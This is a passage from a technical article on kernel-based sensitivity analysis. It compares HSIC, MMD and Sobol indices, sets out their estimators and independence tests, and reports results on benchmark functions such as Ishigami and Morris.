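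E|X − X′||Y − Y′| + E|X − X′| E|Y − Y′| − 2 E[ E(|X − X′| | X) E(|Y − Y′| | Y) ]

Squared distance covariance is the HSIC formula with distances in place of kernels. If both kernels are the distance kernel ½(|a| + |b| − |a − b|), HSIC is exactly a quarter of the squared distance covariance. The terms in |a| and |b| drop out of HSIC because each depends on only one value, which leaves −½|a − b| from each kernel. For X_1 in the product example, the squared distance covariance is 0.5 and the HSIC is 0.125.

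The connection took some years to establish because distance covariance was originally defined as a weighted distance between characteristic functions. For two single variables, the weight is proportional to 1/(s²t²), where s and t are the frequencies for X and Y. *Brownian distance covariance* (2010) keeps this weight because it leads to a simple average of products of distances. But the weight has an infinite integral, so Bochner's theorem does not apply, and no translation-invariant kernel reproduces it, as *Hypothesis testing using pairwise distances and associated kernels (with Appendix)* (2012) explains. The distance kernel avoids this problem because it is not translation-invariant. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) extends the result to a general correspondence between distances and kernels.

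Because of the factor 1/s², distance covariance also gives less weight to fast variation, though the reduction is gentler than with a Gaussian kernel. Dependence at ten times the frequency gets a hundredth of the weight.

### Kernels that make HSIC add up

Subtracting the HSIC of each input from the HSIC of the pair does not reliably measure their interaction, because the result can be negative, which makes no sense as the size of an effect. With the exact-match kernels above, it is 0.122 − 0.071 − 0.145 = −0.094.

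The cause is visible in the kernel. For an input with two equally likely values, the exact-match kernel is ½ + k_0, where k_0 is ½ if the values are equal and −½ if they differ. Multiplying the kernels of two such inputs, with k_1 and k_2 for their k_0 parts, gives

(½ + k_1)(½ + k_2) = ¼ + ½k_1 + ½k_2 + k_1k_2

The pair's HSIC therefore contains only half the effect of each input, so subtracting the full effects removes too much. If the constant is 1 instead of ½, the product becomes 1 + k_1 + k_2 + k_1k_2, and each effect appears once.

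An input kernel of the form K = 1 + k_0 is an ANOVA kernel if k_0 averages to zero over the input's distribution, that is, if E k_0(x, X_i′) = 0 for every x. The kernel of a group A is the product K_A of its members' kernels. When the inputs are independent, the average of K_A(x_A, X_A′) over X_A′ is a product of averages that each equal 1. The second term of the HSIC formula is then E k_Y(Y, Y′) and the third is −2 E k_Y(Y, Y′), which leaves

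HSIC(X_A, Y) = E[ (K_A(X_A, X_A′) − 1) k_Y(Y, Y′) ]

Fellmann and colleagues use this shorter formula for estimation. Expanding the product K_A also produces the decomposition. Write k_B for the product of the k_0 parts of the inputs in B. Then K_A − 1 is the sum of k_B over all non-empty groups B inside A, and so

HSIC(X_A, Y) = Σ HSIC_B, where HSIC_B = E[ k_B(X_B, X_B′) k_Y(Y, Y′) ]

Each part is non-negative because, in terms of features, it is a sum of squares (E[ψ_s(X_B) φ_r(Y)])², where the ψ_s are now the features of k_B. Conversely, the same alternating sum as for Sobol and MMD indices recovers the parts from the HSICs of groups:

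HSIC_A = Σ (−1)^(|A| − |B|) HSIC(X_B, Y)

Da Veiga proved this theorem by a longer route, through orthogonal projections in the RKHS. It leads to indices with a familiar form:

- The first-order HSIC index of X_i is HSIC(X_i, Y) / HSIC(X, Y), where X stands for all the inputs together.
- The total HSIC index of X_i is 1 − HSIC(X_−i, Y) / HSIC(X, Y).

Da Veiga's normalised index for a group A of inputs is HSIC_A / HSIC(X, Y), and these indices add up to 1 over all groups. They need the special kernel construction and do not follow from HSIC alone, as *Hybrid Uncertainty Sensitivity Analysis Based on the HSIC for High-Dimensional Responses* (2026) stresses. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Spatial Sets* (2026), which ranks the inputs of models that output a region of space, instead defines the index of a group as HSIC(X_A, Y) / HSIC(X, Y). This also includes the effects of the smaller groups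 inside A. The two definitions agree for a single input.

### Finding a zero-mean kernel

Few standard kernels meet the zero-mean condition. The best-known exceptions are the Sobolev kernels for inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1. The simplest is

K(u, u′) = 1 + (u − ½)(u′ − ½) + ½B_2(|u − u′|), with B_2(t) = t² − t + 1/6

Both terms after the 1 average to zero over u′. Higher-order versions use more Bernoulli polynomials, the family that includes B_2. All of them are characteristic, but Sarazin recommends the simplest. From the second order on, the kernel is nearly 1 plus a linear kernel, and it detects influential inputs poorly. At order two, the linear feature u − ½ carries about 97% of the weight of k_0.

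The probability integral transform makes other continuous inputs uniform by replacing X_i with F_i(X_i), the probability of a value no larger than X_i. The widely used implementation described in R Documentation's *sensiHSIC* requires this step because it offers ANOVA kernels only for uniform inputs. The transform also makes an input's units irrelevant, since only the ranks of its values enter the index.

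It is also possible to centre an arbitrary kernel k. Let m(x) = E k(x, X_i′) be its average similarity to x, and let m̄ be the average of m. A recipe from Ginsbourger and others sets

k_0(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − m(x) − m(x′) + m̄

and an earlier one from Durrande and others sets

k_0(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − m(x) m(x′) / m̄

Both average to zero over x′. For the exact-match kernel and a fair two-valued input, m(x) and m̄ both equal ½, and both versions give the k_0 above, but in general they differ. Ginsbourger's version only subtracts the mean from each feature, which leaves covariances unchanged. Each single input therefore has the same HSIC as with the original kernel, and only the HSICs of groups change. That seems a good reason to prefer it. Larsen and Alexanderian also use it in the kernels they build for correlated inputs.

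Both constructions need averages over the input's distribution. Da Veiga points to a third, based on Stein's operator, for an input whose density is known only up to a constant factor, as happens when the input has been calibrated against data by Bayesian methods. The Stein kernel uses derivatives of the log density, which don't depend on the unknown constant.

### The Sobolev kernel at work

The features of the simplest Sobolev kernel are √2 cos(πju)/(πj) for j = 1, 2, 3, …, so a cosine with j half-waves between 0 and 1 gets a weight of 1/(πj)². We can see the effect of these weights by applying the HSIC indices to the Ishigami function, sin X_1 + 7 sin² X_2 + 0.1 X_3⁴ sin X_1, with a linear output kernel. This kernel treats the output the same way Sobol indices do, so any difference between the HSIC and Sobol indices comes from the input kernel.

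| Index of the Ishigami function | X_1 alone | X_2 alone | X_1 and X_3 interacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| HSIC, Sobolev input kernels, linear output kernel | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

X_2 ranks first under Sobol but second, by a wide margin, under HSIC. Its effect goes through two full cycles over its range, while that of X_1 goes through one. The Sobolev kernel therefore gives the effect of X_2 about a twelfth of the weight, per unit of variance, that it gives the effect of X_1. Reading the 0.88 as "X_1 explains 88% of the output" would be badly wrong.

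The interaction almost vanishes, and this is typical. Every input in a group multiplies the weight by at most 1/π², about 0.1, so a two-way interaction can never get more than a tenth of the greatest weight available to a single input. Sarazin reports that HSIC interactions are insignificant in most benchmark functions, and had to design examples in which they appear. One adds the term γ cos(πU_1) cos(πU_2) to the Ishigami function, where U_1 and U_2 are the inputs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This is the interaction to which the Sobolev kernel gives the most weight. The estimates below come from 500 runs and give the scores of X_1, X_2 and X_3 in that order:

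| γ | R2-HSIC | First-order HSIC | Total HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.77, 0.13, 0.07 | 0.79, 0.14, 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.05, 0.08, 0.01 | 0.25, 0.40, 0.02 | 0.56, 0.71, 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.28, 0.23, 0.04 | 0.72, 0.66, 0.05 |

At γ = 100 the added term accounts for over 99% of the output variance, and all of that variance is interaction in the Sobol sense. The first-order HSIC indices still add up to 0.55, partly because X_1 and X_2 each change the spread of the output, which a characteristic output kernel counts as an effect of one input. It is also because the HSIC indices give interactions less weight. The R2-HSIC scores add up to only 0.11, so their sum is a poor measure of how much of the output the inputs explain.

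### When the input kernel shrinks to a point

The discount on fast variation weakens as the input kernel gets narrower. Da Veiga shows that in the limit HSIC becomes the MMD index. The proof uses the kernel

k_h(x, x′) = (1/h) κ((x − x′)/h) / √(p(x) p(x′))

where κ is a bump with an area of 1, h is its width and p is the density of X_i. As h shrinks, only pairs with x′ close to x still count. For each x, the average of the numerator over X_i′ tends to p(x), which the denominator cancels. In the formula with the shifts D(x), this leaves E⟨D(X_i), D(X_i)⟩, which is M_i. If we left out the denominator, the limit would give extra weight to the values of X_i that occur most often.

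A linear output kernel then turns M_i into the numerator of the first-order Sobol index. Da Veiga concludes that both kernel measures generalise the Sobol indices, with HSIC the most general of the three. This is mathematically correct, but the limit of a very narrow input kernel is of little use for estimation because hardly any pairs of runs are close enough to count, which brings back the difficulty that HSIC was meant to avoid.

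For an input with finitely many values, the kernel that equals 1/P(X_i = x) when x = x′ and zero otherwise gives M_i exactly, without taking a limit. It is an ANOVA kernel because subtracting 1 leaves a function that averages to zero. When every input uses this kernel, the HSIC indices equal the MMD indices.

### Fair binary inputs

Random masks that hide or keep patches of an image are inputs that take two values with equal probability. For such inputs, *Making Sense of Dependence* uses the kernel 1 + k_0, where k_0 is ½ if the two values are equal and −½ if they differ. This kernel makes the integrals in the centring recipes unnecessary.

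Code each input as z_i = −1 or +1. Then k_0 = ½ z_i z_i′, and for a group A the product is

k_A = 2^(−|A|) z_A z_A′, where z_A is the product of the z_i in A

Averaging k_A times the output kernel gives

HSIC_A = 2^(−|A|) Σ_r (E[z_A φ_r(Y)])²

Now consider the MMD side. If all the inputs are fair and binary, the ANOVA term of φ_r(Y) for the group A is a constant times z_A, and the constant is E[z_A φ_r(Y)]. The variance of the term is the square of that constant. The sum over r is therefore G_A, the group's part of the generalised variance, and

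HSIC_A = G_A / 2^|A|

Each MMD term shrinks by a factor of two for every input in the group. A single input keeps half of its term, a pair keeps a quarter and a group of four keeps a sixteenth. For the product example with the Gaussian output kernel of bandwidth 2:

| | X_1 alone | X_2 alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD term G_A | 0.142 | 0.291 | 0.055 |
| Divisor | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HSIC term | 0.071 | 0.145 | 0.014 |
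| MMD index | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| HSIC index | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.06 |

The difference is small here because the interaction is small. If a model had one main effect and one four-way interaction with equal MMD terms, the HSIC indices would be 0.89 for the main effect and 0.11 for the interaction.

The factor of two comes from the choice of kernel. Doubling k_0 gives the point kernel of the previous subsection, which equals 2 for equal values and 0 otherwise, and removes the discount. Any multiple of k_0 is a valid choice, and a larger one gives more weight to interactions. Analysts who report HSIC indices should therefore say which k_0 they used, because the same model and output kernel can give an interaction share of 6% or 11%, depending on k_0.

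### Zero HSIC and no influence

Larsen and Alexanderian treat an input as having no influence on the output if their HSIC is zero. According to OpenTURNS, analysts commonly classify an input as non-influential if a statistical test finds no evidence that its HSIC differs from zero. Fellmann and colleagues make the stronger claim that the first-order HSIC index and the total index of an input X_i are each zero if and only if X_i and the output are independent.

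First-order Sobol, MMD and HSIC indices can all be zero for an input that the model depends on, as the staircase lamp shows. Its output is Y = X_1 XOR X_2, where the fair bits X_1 and X_2 are the switch positions and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Y is independent of each bit, so all three indices are zero for both inputs.

With the exact-match output kernel, the generalised variance is ½, and all of it comes from the interaction between X_1 and X_2. The HSIC of the pair is ½ divided by 4, or 1/8, which is also HSIC(X, Y). Since HSIC(X_2, Y) = 0, the total HSIC index of X_1 is 1 − 0 = 1, and the same holds for X_2. The total Sobol and MMD indices are also 1, since flipping either bit always changes the output. If the model also had an unused third bit, its first-order indices would be 0, the same as those of the two bits that matter.

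The same thing can happen with a smooth function of continuous inputs. If U_1 and U_2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and Y = cos(2π(U_1 + U_2)), then fixing U_1 only shifts the cosine wave by a constant, which does not change the distribution of Y.

Zero HSIC means that X_i and Y are independent. Learning X_i *alone* then gives no information about Y, but the model may still depend on X_i. A zero total HSIC index rules out this dependence if the model is deterministic, the inputs are independent and the kernels are characteristic, as with Sobolev kernels on the inputs and a Gaussian kernel on the output. This is because no feature of the output then has an ANOVA term that contains X_i, and the features together identify the output.

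The effects cancel exactly only when each switch is up half the time. If each were up 60% of the time, each first-order Sobol index would be about 0.04. An analyst would notice this with enough runs, but with a few dozen they could easily miss it and drop an input whose total index is close to 1.

Da Veiga's 2013 paper notes the weakness of one-at-a-time scores and describes a remedy by Balasubramanian and others. The analyst selects the inputs with high scores, tests each remaining input together with the selected group, adds those that raise the score, and repeats. This finds inputs that interact with one already selected. It fails on the XOR model because neither bit has a high score on its own, so the group stays empty and the next round repeats the same one-at-a-time comparison.

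## Model runs, estimators and tests for zero influence

The formulas for Sobol, MMD and HSIC indices all contain averages over every possible setting of the inputs. An analyst has to estimate these averages from a limited number of model runs, and one run of an engineering simulator can take hours. The estimators differ mainly in how they find pairs of runs that share an input.

### The double loop

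The double loop that Borgonovo used to estimate densities also works for Sobol and MMD indices. It uses m runs at each of n values of X_i, plus m ordinary runs for comparison, which Da Veiga counts as (n + 1)m runs per index. With ten inputs and n = m = 1,000, the first-order indices alone take about ten million runs.

### Pick-freeze

A much cheaper design needs only one rerun for each value of X_i. As before, Y^i is the output of a run that keeps X_i from the first run and redraws everything else. Given X_i, the outputs Y and Y^i are independent and have the same mean, E(Y|X_i). The average of their product is therefore the average of E(Y|X_i)², and subtracting E(Y)² leaves

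Var E(Y|X_i) = Cov(Y, Y^i)

To get all the first-order and total indices, the analyst draws two independent tables of inputs, A and B, each with n rows and d columns, and runs the model on every row of both. Then, for each input i, the analyst copies table B, replaces column i with the one from A, and runs the model on this hybrid table too. The total is n(d + 2) runs. Call the outputs from matching rows Y for table A, Y′ for table B and Y^i for the hybrid. Because Y^i shares X_i with Y and all the other inputs with Y′, it serves for two estimates:

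- The average of Y(Y^i − Y′) estimates Var E(Y|X_i), the numerator of the first-order index.
- The average of Y′(Y^i − Y) estimates Var E(Y|X_−i), which gives the total index.

For the journey planner, suppose a row of A is a bus in heavy traffic on an odd day (40 minutes) and the matching row of B is a train in light traffic on an even day (30 minutes). The hybrid for the vehicle is a bus in light traffic on an even day, which takes 20 minutes. Its inputs differ from the row of B only in the vehicle, so this one pair proves that the vehicle matters. The hybrid for the date always takes the same time as the row of B. Half the average squared difference between Y^i and Y′ estimates the numerator of the total index, and for an unused input it is exactly zero in every sample.

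The MMD version replaces the products with the output kernel. The average of k(Y, Y^i) − k(Y, Y′) estimates M_i, and the average of k(Y′, Y^i) − k(Y, Y′) estimates M_−i, which gives the total index. An analyst who has already estimated Sobol indices can compute MMD indices from the same model runs.

The error of a pick-freeze estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the method takes n(d + 2) model runs, which is a problem when there are many inputs. Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Global Sensitivity Analysis* with 99 inputs and a budget of 1,000 runs. First-order indices alone take n(d + 1) runs, so that budget allows only ten rows per table.

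### HSIC from one sample

HSIC needs only one ordinary sample of n runs, because its input kernel lets every pair of runs contribute. Let K be the n × n table of input similarities and L the table of output similarities. The usual estimate is

tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and H is the identity matrix minus 1/n in every entry. Multiplying by H on both sides centres a table, so that each row and column averages to zero. The trace then equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the two centred tables. This takes on the order of n² operations per input, or about a million for 1,000 runs, which is negligible next to the cost of most simulators. With ANOVA kernels, the same sample also gives the HSIC of any group of inputs, and so the total indices.

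This plain estimate is biased upwards because it includes comparisons of each run with itself. If X_i and Y are independent and both kernels equal 1 for identical values, the estimate averages (1 − a)(1 − b)/(n − 1), where a and b are the average similarities of two independent inputs and of two independent outputs. For the planner's date with exact-match kernels, this average is 0.3125/(n − 1), which is 0.006 with 51 runs, a tenth of the true HSIC of the traffic. As with the MMD, leaving out the self-comparisons removes the bias but allows negative estimates, as Sarazin notes.

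The bias matters much more for total HSIC indices, which multiply the kernels of almost all the inputs. With the simplest Sobolev kernel, the average similarity of a value to itself is 7/6 for one input and (7/6)^d for d inputs, which is 4.7 for ten inputs and about 2,200 for fifty. With 50 inputs, 1,000 runs and a Gaussian output kernel, the self-comparisons add about 2.2 to the estimate of HSIC(X, Y), whose true value is at most 0.1. Every total index is then estimated to be near 1/7, regardless of the model. The bias is below 0.001 in Da Veiga's test on the Ishigami function, which used 1,000 runs and four inputs, including a dummy.

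The HSIC estimate also converges at the rate 1/√n. Da Veiga quotes a bound for the unbiased version with non-negative kernels that never exceed 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

8 √(ln(2/δ) / n)

For 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.49, over three times the largest HSIC in the product example. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 with this bound would take about 94,000 runs. Actual errors are far smaller than the bound. For the planner's date, the standard deviation of the plain estimate with 1,000 runs is about 0.0003. The bound is useful mainly because it does not depend on d or the dimension of the output.

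### Is it really n runs against n(d + 2)?

According to *Making Sense of Dependence*, HSIC reaches the same order of error with n model runs as Sobol indices do with n(d + 2), where d is the number of inputs. For an image divided into 49 patches, Sobol indices therefore need 51 times as many runs. *New statistical methodology for second level global sensitivity analysis* (2019) similarly gives a few hundred simulations for HSIC and several tens of thousands for Sobol indices.

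These counts are right for pick-freeze, but there are other ways to estimate a first-order Sobol index. *Making Sense of Dependence* uses fair binary masks, for which the numerator of a patch's first-order index is a quarter of the squared difference between the average score with the patch kept and the average score with it hidden. One sample of masks gives these averages for all 49 patches. Fel and colleagues needed n(d + 2) runs because they estimated total indices, whereas the HSIC scores are first-order. HSIC's faster timings on image models therefore come partly from estimating a different quantity.

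For a continuous input, the analyst can sort the runs by X_i and pair each with the next, and the last with the first. Neighbouring runs have almost the same X_i and independent values of all other inputs, so the neighbour's output can replace Y^i. Gamboa and colleagues estimate the first-order Sobol numerator by averaging the products of neighbouring outputs and subtracting the squared mean. Sorting the same sample by each input in turn gives all the first-order indices. The idea comes from Chatterjee's correlation coefficient, which converges to the Cramér–von Mises index. Da Veiga extends the method to first-order MMD indices by averaging k(Y, Y^i) over the neighbouring pairs.

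Gamboa and colleagues prove that the error again shrinks like 1/√n if the output is a smooth function of the input with bounded derivatives. For a sum of seven independent uniform inputs, their formulas give a variance 4.6 times lower than pick-freeze for the same number of runs, and within 1% of the lowest variance that any estimator can reach from one ordinary sample.

They also compared the methods on the g-function, a standard test function in product form, using six inputs with first-order indices from 0.46 down to 0.04. With 700 runs, pick-freeze had only 100 rows per table and a typical error of about 0.10 for every input, while the rank estimator's error was 0.03 to 0.04. With 70 runs, the errors were about 0.34 to 0.41 for pick-freeze and 0.11 to 0.13 for ranks. So even with 700 runs, the rank estimator could not reliably distinguish the weakest input from an unused one.

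| Estimator | Runs for d inputs | With d = 10 and n = m = 1,000 | Indices it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double loop | d(n + 1)m | 10,010,000 | First-order Sobol or MMD |
| Pick-freeze | n(d + 2) | 12,000 | First-order and total, Sobol or MMD |
| Ranks | n | 1,000 | First-order Sobol or MMD |
| Nearest neighbours | n | 1,000 | Any group, Sobol or MMD, with bias |
| HSIC | n | 1,000 | First-order HSIC, and any group with ANOVA kernels |

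### What remains of the advantage

HSIC still has a clear advantage for total indices and for groups of inputs. Fellmann and colleagues point out that rank estimators cannot give total Sobol indices, because there is no single way to sort several inputs at once. Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues announced Sobol indices of any order in the 2020 version of their paper, but the 2026 version covers only first-order indices.

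For a group of inputs, the natural replacement for sorting is to pair each run with its nearest neighbour. Da Veiga adapts such an estimator, by Broto and others, to the MMD. It converges to the right value, but possibly very slowly. Among 1,000 uniform points with ten inputs, a box that contains one point on average spans half the range of every input. Neighbours can therefore differ a lot, which makes their outputs less similar than they should be. As a result, the method tends to underestimate what the group explains and overestimate the total index of the input left out. Da Veiga saw bias when the estimator used every sample point instead of a random subset, and suspects that some remained in the later experiments.

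HSIC also has an advantage with small samples. *Sensitivity analysis for sets* (2023) compares four indices on a model whose outputs are maps of pollutant concentration. With 1,000 runs in total, the confidence intervals were satisfactory for all four. With 100, the intervals were still fairly narrow for HSIC but wide for a rank-based index. One reason is that HSIC uses all 4,950 pairs that 100 runs form, while the rank estimator uses only 100 of them. However, HSIC gives less weight to effects that vary quickly with the input, so the two indices measure different quantities and the widths of their intervals are not directly comparable.

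Pick-freeze needs d + 2 times as many model runs as HSIC, but rank-based estimators of first-order indices need no more runs than HSIC. Pick-freeze also requires a model that the analyst can rerun at chosen inputs, so it cannot use existing datasets.

### Testing for independence

An estimated HSIC is almost never exactly zero, even for an input the model doesn't use, so screening the inputs requires knowing how large an estimate chance alone could produce. The null hypothesis is that X_i and Y are independent, which for characteristic kernels is equivalent to their HSIC being zero. The p-value is the probability, under this hypothesis, of an estimate at least as large as the observed one. *Second-level global sensitivity analysis of numerical simulators* (2022) gives the usual rule of rejecting independence if the p-value is below 5% or 10%.

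A permutation test finds the p-value by simulation:

1. Compute the HSIC estimate from the sample.
2. Shuffle the outputs and keep the input column as it is, which destroys any dependence between them.
3. Recompute the estimate, and repeat the shuffling perhaps 1,000 times.
4. Take the fraction of shuffled estimates that are at least as large as the original.

Shuffling the outputs to test for zero influence takes more computation but no further model runs. De Lozzo and Marrel (2014), in *New improvements in the use of dependence measures for sensitivity analysis and screening*, use a bootstrap version of the test, which draws the outputs with replacement instead of shuffling them.

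An asymptotic test replaces the shuffling with a formula. If X_i and Y are independent and n is large, n times the plain estimate behaves like a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables, with weights that depend on the kernels and the two distributions. For the planner's date with exact-match kernels, the sum is Z_1²/8 + 3Z_2²/16, which exceeds 0.95 about 5% of the time. With 50 runs, the analyst would therefore reject independence if the estimate exceeded 0.95/50 = 0.019. The weights are unknown for most models, so analysts commonly fit a gamma distribution to the sum or estimate the weights from the centred similarity tables, a method De Lozzo and Marrel call the spectral approach.

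### Why a p-value does not measure importance

The traffic has an HSIC of 0.0625 and the same null distribution as the date. If the estimate were exactly 0.0625, the asymptotic p-value would be about 0.02 with 20 runs and about one in 70 million with 100 runs. The larger sample gives stronger evidence of the same influence. A p-value of 0.3 may mean that the input is unused or that the sample is too small. With 1,000 shuffles, permutation p-values often cannot rank the strongest inputs because they are all zero.

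Practitioners therefore tend to select inputs and rank them in separate steps. *An efficient methodology for the analysis and modeling of computer experiments* (2017) selects inputs by independence tests, then ranks the selected ones by R2-HSIC and uses that order to build a surrogate model step by step. *The ICSCREAM methodology* (2020) applies permutation tests at the 5% level to two simulations of a reactor losing its coolant, and selects a little over twenty inputs as influential in each. It also keeps about five inputs with p-values between 5% and 10% as a secondary group, in case the screening results are not yet stable.

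### How many runs a test needs

De Lozzo and Marrel measured the reliability of such tests on a function by Morris and others, in which five inputs matter and the rest do nothing. They drew between 10 and 200 runs, tested each input at the 5% level, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The table shows the bootstrap tests with 50 unused inputs:

| Runs | Influential inputs detected, HSIC | Influential inputs detected, distance correlation | All 55 inputs sorted correctly, HSIC | All 55 inputs sorted correctly, distance correlation |
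|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| 25 | 39% | 58% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 70% | 89% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% | 7% | 7% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 7% | 7% |

With 100 runs, fewer than two per input, the tests found nearly every influential input, which no pick-freeze design could do with so few runs. But they almost never classified all 55 inputs correctly, and more runs would not help. Each unused input has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of no false alarms among 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The asymptotic test for distance correlation classified every input correctly 48% of the time with 200 runs because it is too conservative, with a false-alarm rate of only 1.4%. An analyst who wants a list without false alarms should set a stricter threshold, though this makes weak inputs easier to miss.

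The reported rates of correct sorting with 10 and 25 unused inputs are too high for a 5% false-alarm rate. At 200 runs, the HSIC bootstrap test's rates are 79% with 10 unused inputs and 60% with 25. These rates would fit 5 and 10 unused inputs, so the columns are probably mislabelled.

The benchmark is also easy. The conditional mean of the output is linear in each influential input, and these linear effects make up about 95% of the variance, so ordinary correlation should detect them. De Lozzo and Marrel report that correlation failed with 500 runs, because its average p-value was 1 for the influential inputs and 0.5 for the others. A p-value for a dependent pair should be close to 0, so they may have recorded one minus the p-value. The near-linearity may also explain why distance correlation beat HSIC here, since distance correlation puts more weight on broad trends than their fairly narrow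 Gaussian kernel does.

### More powerful tests

The kernel's bandwidth affects what a test can detect, so a test with a single bandwidth may miss a dependence that exists. Albert, Laurent and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive test of independence based on HSIC measures*, combine tests over several kernels into one procedure with theoretical guarantees, so the analyst does not have to pick a kernel.

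One can also test the total HSIC-ANOVA index instead of the first-order one. Sarazin shuffles only the column of X_i and leaves the other inputs attached to their outputs, because shuffling the outputs would break their link with every input at once. The null hypothesis is then that X_i is independent of the output and the other inputs jointly. This hypothesis is better for screening, because a switch of the staircase lamp violates it even though the switch's own HSIC with the output is zero.

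Sarazin compared the two tests on the Ishigami function with the added interaction term γ cos(πU_1) cos(πU_2), using 50 runs and 200 repetitions. The entries are the fractions of samples in which each test detected the input:

| γ | Test | X_1 | X_2 | X_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | HSIC | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 0 | Total HSIC-ANOVA | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 10 | HSIC | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| 10 | Total HSIC-ANOVA | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
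| 100 | HSIC | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| 100 | Total HSIC-ANOVA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The total test is much more powerful when the interaction is strong, and it requires only extra arithmetic. *Recent advances in the understanding and implementation of the HSIC-ANOVA decomposition* (Sarazin, Marrel and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of the test for different sample sizes. The gain in power is probably smaller for interactions that the kernel weights less heavily than this one.

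X_2 has the largest first-order Sobol index of the Ishigami function, 0.44. Yet in the rows for γ = 0, with only 50 runs per sample, the HSIC test detected it in just 7% of samples, hardly more often than it would flag an unused input. An analyst who screened by HSIC alone would usually have fixed X_2 at a constant value. The test misses X_2 because, again, the input kernel gives less weight to fast variation. The rank estimator pairs runs that are much closer together. For an unused input and 50 runs, its estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so an index of 0.44 would stand out clearly in most samples.

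## Do the indices rank inputs differently? Results on test functions and simulators

The Ishigami function, Y = sin X_1 + 7 sin² X_2 + 0.1 X_3⁴ sin X_1, is useful for comparing the indices because its three inputs affect the output in different ways. X_1 has an effect of its own. X_2 acts independently of the other inputs, and the output rises and falls twice as X_2 crosses its range. X_3 only scales the effect of X_1, so the mean output is the same at every value of X_3.

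### The Ishigami function

Da Veiga added a fourth input that the function ignores and estimated Sobol, MMD and HSIC indices in 50 repetitions. With 1,000 rows per table, pick-freeze took 6,000 runs per repetition, and the MMD indices reused the runs of the Sobol indices. HSIC needed only 1,000 runs. Both kernel measures had a Gaussian output kernel with the median bandwidth, and HSIC had Sobolev kernels on the inputs. (The formula printed in that paper lacks the factor 0.1, but the results include a total Sobol index of about 0.25 for X_3, which fits only the usual version. Without the factor it would be 0.61.)

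The first-order Sobol index of X_3 is zero, but its MMD index showed a main effect. The output has a mean of 3.5 both when X_3 is 0 and when it is at either end of its range, but the standard deviation rises from 2.6 to 8.0. The MMD indices also showed the strong interactions that a Gaussian output kernel tends to produce, even for X_2.

HSIC showed almost no interactions, and it ranked the inputs in the same order as the total Sobol indices. Da Veiga's explanation is that a first-order HSIC index already covers so many kinds of influence that little is left over for interactions, and the matching order seems to support this. The discount that the input kernel applies to interactions is a simpler explanation, and the matching order is largely luck. The table sets the exact Sobol indices beside Sarazin's HSIC estimates from 500 runs:

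| Input | First-order Sobol | Total Sobol | First-order HSIC | Total HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| X_2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| X_3 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The total Sobol index is 0.56 for X_1 and 0.44 for X_2, while the HSIC of X_1 is about six times that of X_2. If we raise the coefficient of sin² X_2 from 7 to 8, the total Sobol indices become 0.49 for X_1 and 0.51 for X_2, so X_2 ranks first. HSIC would still rank X_1 first, because such a small change cannot close a sixfold gap.

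The sizes of the indices matter as well as their order. An engineer who saw a total HSIC index of 0.14 for X_2 might decide to freeze it. By Sobol′'s result on freezing, the scaled error would then be at least 0.44, whatever value the engineer chose for X_2.

In the earlier paper on dependence measures, Da Veiga used the Ishigami function with a coefficient of 5 instead of 7, which gives total Sobol indices of 0.71 for X_1, 0.29 for X_2 and 0.31 for X_3. With 200 runs and 100 repetitions, the distance correlation of each input with the output followed these indices closely, while the total indices took 600 runs to estimate. Distance correlation detects X_3 only because X_3 changes the spread of the output by itself. It would miss a pure interaction, such as that of the staircase lamp's switches, contrary to Da Veiga's conclusion that it has the potential to detect any interaction.

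The same paper tests an index that combines the two approaches. The first-order Sobol index is the correlation between the outputs of two runs that share X_i, and Da Veiga replaced the ordinary correlation with a distance correlation or a normalised HSIC. On the Ishigami function, this index detected X_3 and gave results similar to those of the density-based indices. It still requires the reruns of a pick-freeze design.

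### When the effects simply add up

The indices disagree very little on two other functions in that paper. The first, from Linkletter and others, is a weighted sum of eight inputs whose coefficients halve from one to the next, and it has two more inputs that it doesn't use. Its largest Sobol indices are 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01. The second, from Loeppky and others, has ten inputs, three of which matter, and interactions account for less than 1% of the variance. For the first function, with 500 runs and 100 repetitions, Da Veiga found that density-based indices, distance correlation and HSIC all gave the same information as the Sobol indices. The conclusion for the second was similar.

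This is expected, because all ten inputs of each function are uniform between 0 and 1. In a sum they differ only in their coefficients, and a larger coefficient means a larger effect by any sensible measure. Additivity alone does not guarantee that the indices give the same ranking, because the two adjustments in the earlier delivery estimate are also added together and the indices rank them differently.

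The indices did differ in practice on the unused inputs, which distance correlation and HSIC identified easily and consistently across repetitions. Da Veiga therefore suggested that these two measures could replace the usual screening methods when there are many inputs and few runs.

### Twenty or thirty inputs and fifty runs

To test this, Da Veiga used the function by Morris and others, this time with 30 inputs of which five matter, and estimated the indices from only 50 runs, repeating the experiment 100 times. On average, the first-order Sobol estimates identified the five influential inputs, but in many repetitions an influential input was indistinguishable from an unused one. The density-based indices failed completely, while distance correlation and HSIC separated the influential inputs from the unused ones.

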